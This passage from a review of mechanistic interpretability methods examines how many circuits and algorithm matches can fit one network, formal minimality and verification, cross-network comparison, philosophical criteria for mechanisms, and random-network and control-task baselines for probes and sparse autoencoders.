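We have to choose a threshold for each neuron, above which its activation counts as "true". If we choose 0.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, the first means "at least one input is 1" and the second means "both inputs are 1". The output is then true when the first neuron is true and the second is not. If we choose 1.5 and 0.25 instead, the two meanings swap, and the output is true when the second neuron is true and the first is not. Both interpretations are correct for every input.

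The researchers found an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations for each of the 85 circuits, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because they ignored interpretations in which several neurons share one operation.

For "what-then-where", the researchers used interchange interventions to test two algorithms on the same network. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first or only the second is true. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to the network.

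Interventions are a stricter test than agreement with the activations. In the two-neuron network, we can run the input (0, 1) but set the first neuron to 2, its value for (1, 1). The output becomes 6 − 2 = 4, which we count as true. This is correct under the first interpretation, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is still false. Under the second interpretation, "both" has become true, so the output should be false. The swap therefore rules out the second interpretation. Similar swaps might rule out many of the 45,543 interpretations, but the 159 matches had already passed this kind of test.

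As the researchers widened the networks' inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of circuits and interpretations, but only up to about four operations. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

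These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so one circuit may just be another with idle neurons added. Some algorithms are also variants of each other. In one network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR matched perfectly. The first was "at least one, and not both". The second was "not (both or neither)", which describes the same neurons with "true" and "false" exchanged. The other two added a redundant check.

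Still, two different neurons could stand for "at least one" in the first formula, so even this one idea had no single location. The two algorithms in the main example really are different, because the second has a variable for "only the first input is true" that the first lacks.

### Minimal circuits and proofs

Requiring circuits to have no unnecessary parts rules out many of these candidates. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions of this requirement and illustrate them with a network that has inputs x and y and six components. Component 1 copies y, components 2 and 3 copy x, components 4 and 5 compute x XOR y, and component 6 is always false. The output is true when an odd number of components are true. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the output always equals y.

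| Requirement | Example of a circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of its components breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| No smaller circuit works | 1 |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 shows why the second requirement is too weak. Removing any one component makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves it faithful. A search that removes one component at a time may therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

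Even the third requirement leaves five circuits in this network. One is component 1 alone, and the others pair component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. These are different explanations, because component 1 copies the answer, whereas each pair computes it from x and from whether x and y differ. The fourth requirement selects component 1. It would not choose between two identical circuits in the same model, since they are equally small.

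Hadad and colleagues also address the problem that researchers test circuits only on samples. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a program called a verifier to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input within a small distance of the test images. Only 19.2% of the circuits that an ordinary search found in a network for handwritten digits had this property. When the search required a proof at each step, every circuit it found had the property, but the circuits averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each took ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

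A similar proof can cover a whole range of replacement values. In the digit network, 55.7% of the circuits found with mean values remained faithful across the range.

So far these methods work only for small image classifiers. They can show that a circuit is faithful without showing that it is the only faithful one. Someone still has to choose the range of inputs and the permitted difference.

### From one network to another

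Researchers often want to generalise from the network they studied to others like it. The flyvis networks are a good test because all 50 trained copies have the same wiring, taken from maps of the fly's brain, and differ only in connection strengths and a few cell properties. Dhawan started each search with 21 cell types and added others until six of the eight kinds of motion-sensitive cell kept their preferred direction. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 copies and failed in the other 25. The cell type Mi1 was in all the successful circuits, and Mi4 was in 17 of them. The pathway that anatomists associate with motion was enough in only 4 of the 50 copies.

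The circuits also changed depending on whether they were described by cell types or by connections. In the six closely studied copies where the search succeeded, it added 4 to 9 cell types, along with 71 to 164 kinds of connection between them. Only 13 to 31 kinds of connection remained after Dhawan removed the unneeded ones. He cautions that this is partly to be expected, because adding one cell type adds many connections at once.

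A network can have many possible interpretations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks work in the same way without having to state any interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should not affect how it does the task. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

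Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that sort scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against networks that count. On the indirect object task, the average was 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in those families.

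The test could save work, because an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one. But it needs a circuit, so its results depend on the choices behind that circuit, and it relies on a linear measure of similarity. Sun and Toneva also found that asking whether two algorithms are the same, without fixing a level of abstraction, leads to pathological definitions.

### Rules for parts and levels

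Philosophers of biology had already faced the problem of choosing parts and levels. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall considers how a nerve cell exposed to neurotransmitters at one end releases them at the other. Franklin-Hall compares the textbook explanation, which describes membrane channels, with three bad explanations that also describe organised parts and connect the input to the output.

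One explanation makes a causation error because it mentions a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies exposure but has no effect on the release. Another divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. This is causally accurate, but it makes a carving error because nobody would regard quarters of a cell as its natural parts. The last makes a zooming error because it describes every atom.

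In neural networks, the vibration corresponds to a property that a probe can read but the network never uses. The quarters correspond to an arbitrary division of a layer's neurons, and the description of the atoms corresponds to the complete formula for a language model.

Defenders of mechanistic explanation say that a good explanation should describe causes, divide a system into its natural parts and choose the right level. Franklin-Hall argues that they have not turned these slogans into rules that exclude bad explanations. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016), she similarly argues that Woodward's interventionism does not effectively restrict which variables we may use, so it gives either no grounds for preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or grounds for preferring them too strongly.

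Carl Craver's mutual manipulability is the best-known candidate for such a rule. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain it with a roundworm that backs up when someone taps its head. A nerve cell belongs to the mechanism if it is part of the worm, some change to the cell's activity changes how the worm backs up, and some change to how the worm backs up changes the cell's activity. An experimenter can silence the cell and watch the worm, then tap the worm and record from the cell. To test an attention head, we would overwrite its activation and check the model's answer, then change the input sentence and record the head's activation.

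Michael Baumgartner and other critics called this rule incoherent because the worm's backing up consists of what its parts do, so we cannot manipulate the whole as a separate cause of the parts' activity. Craver and colleagues answer that the rule was about evidence, not about what makes something a component. They revise it to require matched experiments on the part and the whole, and propose that components are whatever lies causally between the input and the output.

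Craver's rule excludes the vibrating membrane, because stopping the vibration would not stop the release. But each quarter of the nerve cell seems to pass, because it is part of the cell, damaging it would prevent the release, and exposure to neurotransmitters changes its state. A whole layer of a neural network would pass for the same reasons. The rule also does not determine what a part computes. In the two-neuron XOR network, each neuron passes, whichever one we label "both".

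Backup heads are a different problem, because overwriting one may have little effect while the main heads are working. Craver and colleagues offer their rule only as a sufficient condition, so a head that fails it may still be a component. This makes the rule less useful for meeting Craver's own standard, quoted in Baumgartner and Casini (2025), that an explanation should describe "all and only" the relevant components. Completeness is meant to test whether an explanation includes all of them, and minimality whether it includes only them.

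### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

Many philosophers of science think that one phenomenon can have several good explanations because people have different goals and simplify in different ways. This view, called pluralism, applies to much of the disagreement about circuits. In the transformer that counts "x" characters, one circuit includes what the network needs on every input, and the other includes only what makes its answers differ. The connection that carries positions belongs only to the first. Both circuits are correct, and nobody needs to choose between them as long as researchers say which replacement they used, as Miller and colleagues and Dhawan both ask them to do.

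Pluralism is a weaker excuse for the XOR results, because there the goal and the method were fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. It mentions classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But physicists know that these formulations will continue to agree because they can translate one into the other, while two circuits that agree on the tested inputs may give different answers on others.

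The opposite view is that if conflicting explanations can all meet the same criteria, those criteria are too weak to support any of them. This is convincing when researchers claim to have found the only mechanism behind a behaviour, and many write as if they had. The paper on XOR lists phrases such as "discover the circuit" from six well-known studies.

More modest claims would still be true if we found another circuit that did as well. For example, 26 heads would still recover 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name when we replace the other heads with their means. But if the other circuit followed a different procedure, we would have reason to doubt that GPT-2 finds the name by eliminating the repeated one.

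Having several circuits for one behaviour also matters to anyone who wants to change a model. If two circuits can each produce the behaviour, removing one leaves the behaviour in place. Wang and colleagues found this when they removed the heads that copy the name.

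## Would the same method find an explanation where there is none?

Thousands of circuits can pass the same test, and a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm. A high score therefore means little until we know how easy it is to get. One way to check is to run the method on a case where there is nothing to find. If it still produces an explanation, its success elsewhere is not good evidence. Researchers have tried this with meaningless labels, untrained networks and randomly chosen circuits.

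### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes this way. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations for a control task, in which they randomly assigned a part of speech to every word in the vocabulary. Each word kept its label throughout, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

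Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 neurons is nearly as accurate on the meaningless task, so it might have reached 97.3% largely by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten neurons barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech and made memorising much harder.

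Suppose a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs with 90% accuracy. For the control task, we label each word in the vocabulary by tossing a coin. If the probe gets 88% on the control task, its selectivity is 2 percentage points, and it can memorise an arbitrary label for most words. It could then get most nouns and verbs right by memorising how each word is normally used, so we have no reason to think that the layer represents nouns as a group. If the probe gets only 55% on the control task, its selectivity is 35 points. It can hardly memorise anything, since guessing would give 50%, so to reach 90% on the real task it must be relying on something that nouns have in common in the activations.

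Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are more accurate partly because word identity is easier to decode from that layer.

### What selectivity cannot show

These figures are for ELMo, which is now obsolete, and within a year *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had proposed an alternative that needed less tuning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still teaches selectivity as a baseline for probes.

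Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words. Subtracting accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the linguistic task therefore compares tasks that require different skills.

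Hewitt and Liang also assumed that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. The random label depends only on the word, and the activations usually identify the word, so they also contain information about the random label. The paper describes a probe that got 74.48% on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

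This is why selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked two language models through training and probed for how far each word is from the word it depends on grammatically. Selectivity was below zero at every stage, because a probe can read which word is present more easily than how the sentence is put together. But selectivity rose steadily as the models trained, so the negative values do not show that the models had learned nothing about this distance.

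A control task works best when researchers design it around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied over. States from early steps worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the step. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same step. All 50 probes beat this control, which shows that they had detected more than the step.

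Shuffling labels among individual examples is easier but proves less. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted cases into three classes with up to 91% accuracy, and with shuffled labels the average fell to 33%, the same as guessing. But no probe, however powerful, can do better than guessing on unseen cases when the labels have no pattern. This control can reveal a mistake such as test answers leaking into the training data, but not a probe that memorises words, because shuffling leaves no consistent link between words and labels for the probe to memorise and reuse.

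Some controls do overturn results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's colour from certain activations. In one Llama model, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but with random labels the figure was 88.2%. The control did at least as well as the real labels in all six models, so the researchers withdrew all six positive results.

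### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

We can also apply the same method to a network with random weights, rather than changing the labels. Researchers have done this most prominently with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its input through a much wider middle layer, whose neurons are called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time, so the autoencoder represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept.

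There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model usually reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "economic development". A language model then predicts from the description alone which words in other passages activate the latent. If the predictions score well, the latent counts as interpretable. The description is a linking assumption, and this score is the main evidence for it.

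Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each autoencoder's middle layer was 64 times as wide as the activation vector, with 32 latents active at a time. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the same models before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word's vector, so that a repeated word had a different vector each time. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

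In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for the noise were close to chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored noticeably lower than trained ones. On other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations, trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the noise.

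The latents in random and trained networks were different. One latent from a fully random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. It had detected a string of letters, but the language model's description mentioned people or entities with authority over something, a meaning the latent did not have. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions, while latents in random networks did not become more varied from layer to layer. The average score does not show this difference, because a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

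Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial activation vectors by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew which directions an autoencoder should find. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as is realistic, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors. The type Heap and colleagues had used recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

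They then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The restricted version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary one. It was equally good at editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

This comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because a direction that can turn 37 degrees can still learn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees toward that feature leaves them about 53 degrees apart. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. But in a test that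 used the single best latent to detect a concept, completely random directions did as well as learned ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) checked its own sparse autoencoder results against a random set of directions. Both detected traces of fine-tuning (further training on examples) in a model's activations, so the paper does not treat the traces as evidence about the autoencoder's features.

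### Structure that comes from the input

Heap and colleagues point out that finding interpretable features in a random network need not be a mistake. A random network still computes something, and the autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. For example, the latent for "Stark" does detect "Stark".

A simple calculation shows how a network can preserve structure without learning anything. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, mostly zero, recording which features are present, and D contains a direction for each feature. A layer multiplies x by its weights W. The result is

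Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is still a sum of a few directions, even if W is random. Real layers also apply a non-linear step, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such a step sometimes made their inputs look sparser. The noise control fits this account, because the interpretable features disappeared once words no longer had consistent vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure or add to it.

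A positive result on a random network therefore isn't always false, but if the same score appears without training, it isn't evidence of what training produced. In the example of nouns and verbs, the probe with a selectivity of 35 might also get 88% on random networks. It would then be detecting a real regularity in the activations, but one that was probably already in the input, perhaps in how the words are spelled.

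Researchers can also test for this by comparing the method with one that doesn't use the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with classifiers that saw only short strings of characters from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined two methods in which a language model describes another model's activations in words. Neither did better than a baseline with no access to those activations. According to a later paper, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), how much such methods reveal beyond the input text is still under debate.

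Some methods do find little in random networks, as they should. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in the raw activations of language models. When the models had random weights, the search found none of the features in two models and 11 in a third. The scores were still somewhat better than guessing, which the paper attributes to similarities between word vectors that remain after random layers.

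### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with standard methods. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. A scan consists of many small measurements, and the analysis had not corrected for testing so many at once. If we test 1,000 measurements at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

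*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a version of BERT whose weights are random. Across 300 film reviews, several features of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. The standard statistical correction would screen out these chance correlations, but it does not help when a probe on a random network does much better than guessing, because that result is not due to chance.

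The paper therefore proposes a different null hypothesis, which is the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. Usually the null hypothesis is that the probe is guessing. Here it is that the explanation's score comes from random computation. We randomise the network B times, apply the whole method to each copy, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

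If none of 100 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and we reject the null hypothesis at the 5% threshold. If ten do, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, and we don't reject it. If we reject it, we can say that the trained network scores better than we would expect from a random one, but not that the network uses the property or that no other explanation would fit.

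When the researchers probed the trained BERT for whether reviews were positive, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's results were distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from the word vectors, and passing them through random layers does not destroy it.

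The result also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In a test on Pythia, the researchers kept the trained word vectors, randomised the later layers, and probed for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. This test measures only what the later layers contribute, because the word vectors already contained some geographic information from training.

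### Testing circuits

Testing a circuit requires a different comparison, because the question is whether this part of the network matters more than other parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces five tests for circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What we can say if we reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other | The circuit does not match the model |
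| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the remainder's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Information about the task remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing most randomly added ones | The connection is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | It is more faithful than at least 90% of them |
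| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | It does more harm at least 90% of the time |

The tests of equivalence, independence and minimality start by assuming that the circuit is good, so it passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Passing is weak support, because a test with too little data may miss a real fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The tests of sufficiency and partial necessity start by assuming that the circuit is no better than random circuits, so passing them is positive evidence, but only that it is better than those.

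Shi and colleagues ran the tests on six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, including the one that outputs the share of "x" characters, and these passed the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 failed all three, as did a circuit GPT-2 uses to complete phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. About 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and half of those in the year circuit could be removed without making the circuit much less faithful.

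Both circuits did much better on sufficiency and were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The results for partial necessity were harder to interpret. With one way of replacing activations, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by this damage alone.

Researchers who try many circuits and report the best one can still get a false positive, as in the salmon study. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers revise a circuit based on earlier results.

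### Faults that are not due to chance

These controls detect explanations that would have been available whatever the network had learned. For example, powerful alignment maps matched untrained Pythia models perfectly, so running the same maps on randomly initialised copies would show that the trained model's score was not unusual. Control tasks detect probes that can memorise, and random circuits show whether almost any large part of a model would work as well as the proposed circuit.

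An explanation can pass all these tests and still be wrong. A probe may detect a property that the network learned but doesn't use. Each of the 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly in one small network would probably beat most random circuits, so we can't use the comparison to choose among them. Parasite features are even harder to catch this way, because they depend on real directions in a trained model. A random network is unlikely to have such clean directions for a subject's gender and the verb's form, so the trained model would probably do better. We could correctly conclude that training made the difference, but the connection between gender and the verb would still come from the map.

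To test a map, we need to check whether the same method also finds a false explanation of the same trained network. Testing for carries of the wrong size discredited the supposed carry variable in Llama. The test works like Hewitt and Liang's random labels, but uses a false algorithm instead of false parts of speech.

The choice of false algorithm matters, however. On the hierarchical equality task, powerful reversible maps fitted the usual algorithm to a random network. But a researcher whose only control was the algorithm that stores the first object would have concluded that such maps could not fit just anything.

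## Must an explanation predict cases it was not fitted to?

Researchers who fit a map or a probe usually hold back some examples to test it on. These examples tend to come from the same source as the rest, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar cases. Some researchers and philosophers therefore want an explanation to predict more, such as what a network will do with different kinds of input, in a new version of the task, or after further training. Nagel similarly required reductions to suggest new laws.

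### The argument from generalisation

Geiger and colleagues deny that every match between a network and an algorithm explains much. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. We want a computational explanation to tell us what a system will do in circumstances we have not observed.
2. An algorithm tells us this about a new input only if the system treats the input as another case of the same algorithm, so that the states matched to the algorithm's variables take the right values.
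3. A match on the inputs studied so far gives no reason to expect this, because an unrestricted map can produce one for almost any large network that solves the task.
4. So a match explains what we want to know only if the map picks out states that the system itself sets correctly for new inputs.

The first premise is about our interests, and someone who cares about only one network and a fixed list of inputs can reject it. But Geiger and colleagues point out that a "task" usually covers more inputs than anyone has listed. For example, checking whether a price lies between two amounts is the same task in dollars and in Turkish lira. The third premise is much weaker for rotations, because they cannot store a long table of cases.

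All algorithms that solve a task give the same answers, including on new inputs. If the child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces also succeeds with arrows, her success fits the hypothesis that she compares *left* and *right*, but it fits any other correct method equally well. To tell these methods apart, we need interventions on new inputs, where the algorithms give different results, or mistakes, because different methods may fail on different inputs.

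### Unfamiliar names

Sutter and colleagues matched the name-completion algorithm perfectly to a Pythia model with random weights. The training and test data for the map shared names but no sentences. They then repeated the experiment on the middle layer of the 410-million-weight model, this time testing interventions on inputs with completely different names.

| Model and map | New sentences, familiar names | New sentences, new names |
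|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reversible map | perfect | no match, even with complex maps |
| Trained, reversible map | nearly perfect | perfect |
| Trained, linear map | nearly perfect | reasonably high |

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the match with the random model may have depended on the shared names. A random network gives each name its own activations, so a flexible map could learn to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" separately, but this would not help with a name that was not in its training data. In the trained model, the maps must have relied on something that works for names in general. Testing with new names therefore revealed a trivial match that the ordinary test had not detected.

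Testing on new cases would not have exposed all of these maps. In the experiments with perceptrons, the inputs were lists of random numbers from a continuous range, so practically every test input was new to the map. Reversible maps still did well with algorithms that the perceptrons did not use. Apparently, a map can handle a new list of random numbers much more easily than a new name. A researcher who reports that a map "generalises" therefore has to say how the new cases differ from the old ones.

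### Predicting a model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a variable located in a model on ordinary examples of a task could predict which answers the model would get wrong after the examples changed. They mainly used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They took their algorithms from earlier studies and located the variables with distributed alignment search.

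Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has properly computed the algorithm's inner variable. In the name task, this variable records whether the correct name comes first or second. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar sentence with the first name. The researchers copy the variable's state from this run into runs on several ordinary sentences that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model gives the first name there too, the variable holds the value that the original answer requires, and the method predicts that this answer is correct. If the results are mixed, the model has probably not computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a mistake.

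Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. They changed each of five tasks in two ways that should not affect the correct procedure. The scores below, for one change to each task, give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

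| Task | Change | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | currency format | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name completion | language of the names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | examples in the prompt | 90 → 78 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions | distracting text | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
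| Following an instruction | rephrased prompt | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

(Where Huang and colleagues tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best score.)

On the original price task, the probe scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907. With a new currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.627. On rephrased name-completion sentences, the probe scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

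This is good evidence for the second step of the argument. The model tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs when the located variable has the wrong value, as we would expect if the model uses that variable. Geiger and colleagues cite the study for this reason. But the study compares located variables with other features of the model, not a true algorithm with a false one. We don't know how well a parasite feature would have predicted the same mistakes. The invented rule about gender and verbs already fails on ordinary sentences. The supposed carry variable in Llama is a harder case, because an algorithm that carries gets every sum right. Researchers would have to check whether the variable has the wrong value when Llama adds incorrectly.

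Huang and colleagues also found that a feature can do well in interventions but predict poorly. In general, the higher a feature's interchange intervention accuracy, the better it predicted correct answers. This relation disappeared as the accuracy approached 1, and some features in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly. They think the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might register both ends of a price range correctly and then make a mistake in the comparison.

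They suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable do equally well in interventions, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts whether the model is correct. This makes sense for someone who wants warning of mistakes. But using it to test which location is real would wrongly count against variables that the model computes early and reliably.

### Two inputs that always agree

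An explanation can pass its tests and still be wrong about the cause. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two inner neurons. The first neuron copies x, the second copies y, and the output copies the first neuron, so y has no effect on the output. Suppose also that x and y are equal in all our data, so we only see (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Our algorithm has one input, which it copies to an inner variable and then to the output. We match the algorithm's input to y and its inner variable to the first neuron.

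| Run | x | y | First neuron | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner variable set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner variable set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The match is based on the false claim that y determines the output, yet it is perfect in the first four rows, including the interventions. The error shows only in the last row, where x and y differ. Allowing only linear maps would not rule out this match, because it uses single neurons as they are.

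Adding the condition x = y to our explanation makes all its predictions about ordinary runs correct, but leaves it just as wrong about what causes the output. We could discover this without any new input by overwriting the second neuron, which carries y, and finding that the output doesn't change. New interventions can therefore reveal errors that new inputs satisfying x = y cannot. One could reply that every explanation has a limited range. The handmade network for hierarchical equality also follows its algorithm only within a certain range of numbers, but its explanation is right about what happens within that range.

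No finite number of tests can completely rule out errors on untested inputs. For any explanation that fits a network on the tested inputs, we can describe a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but has an extra component that activates on one other input and reverses the output. The explanation fits both networks on the tested inputs but is wrong about the second network on the other input. To trust the explanation on untested inputs, we have to assume something about which networks training is likely to produce.

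### When prediction and explanation come apart

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanations and predictions were the same kind of argument, differing only in whether we give them before or after the event. Later philosophers raised counterexamples, such as a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Similarly, the probe that scored 0.955 on the price task predicted the model's mistakes very well but didn't explain why the model made them. Prediction is therefore not enough for explanation, but Geiger and colleagues only need it to be necessary.

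An explanation can meet the requirement to predict new cases even when the network it explains does not generalise. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to its training examples and fails on everything else. "It looks the answers up" is a good explanation of its behaviour, and it predicts that the network will do badly on new inputs.

An explanation of a single event, such as one strange answer to one prompt, is a harder case because the cause may be a combination of words that never occurs again. Even so, the explanation should imply that changing a certain word or activation would have changed the answer, and we can test this by running the model again with that change. On Woodward's view, something that implied nothing about the effects of such changes would not be an explanation. So an explanation must predict the results of some interventions nobody used to fit it, but it need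 not apply to a wide range of inputs.

Sometimes there are no new inputs left to test. If XOR has only four possible inputs, all 85 circuits in the small XOR network already give the right answer to each of them, so no further input could favour one circuit over another. Predictions about further training might still distinguish them, since two circuits that agree now could change differently. The experiments of Huang and colleagues do not test this, because they altered the inputs and left the model's weights unchanged.

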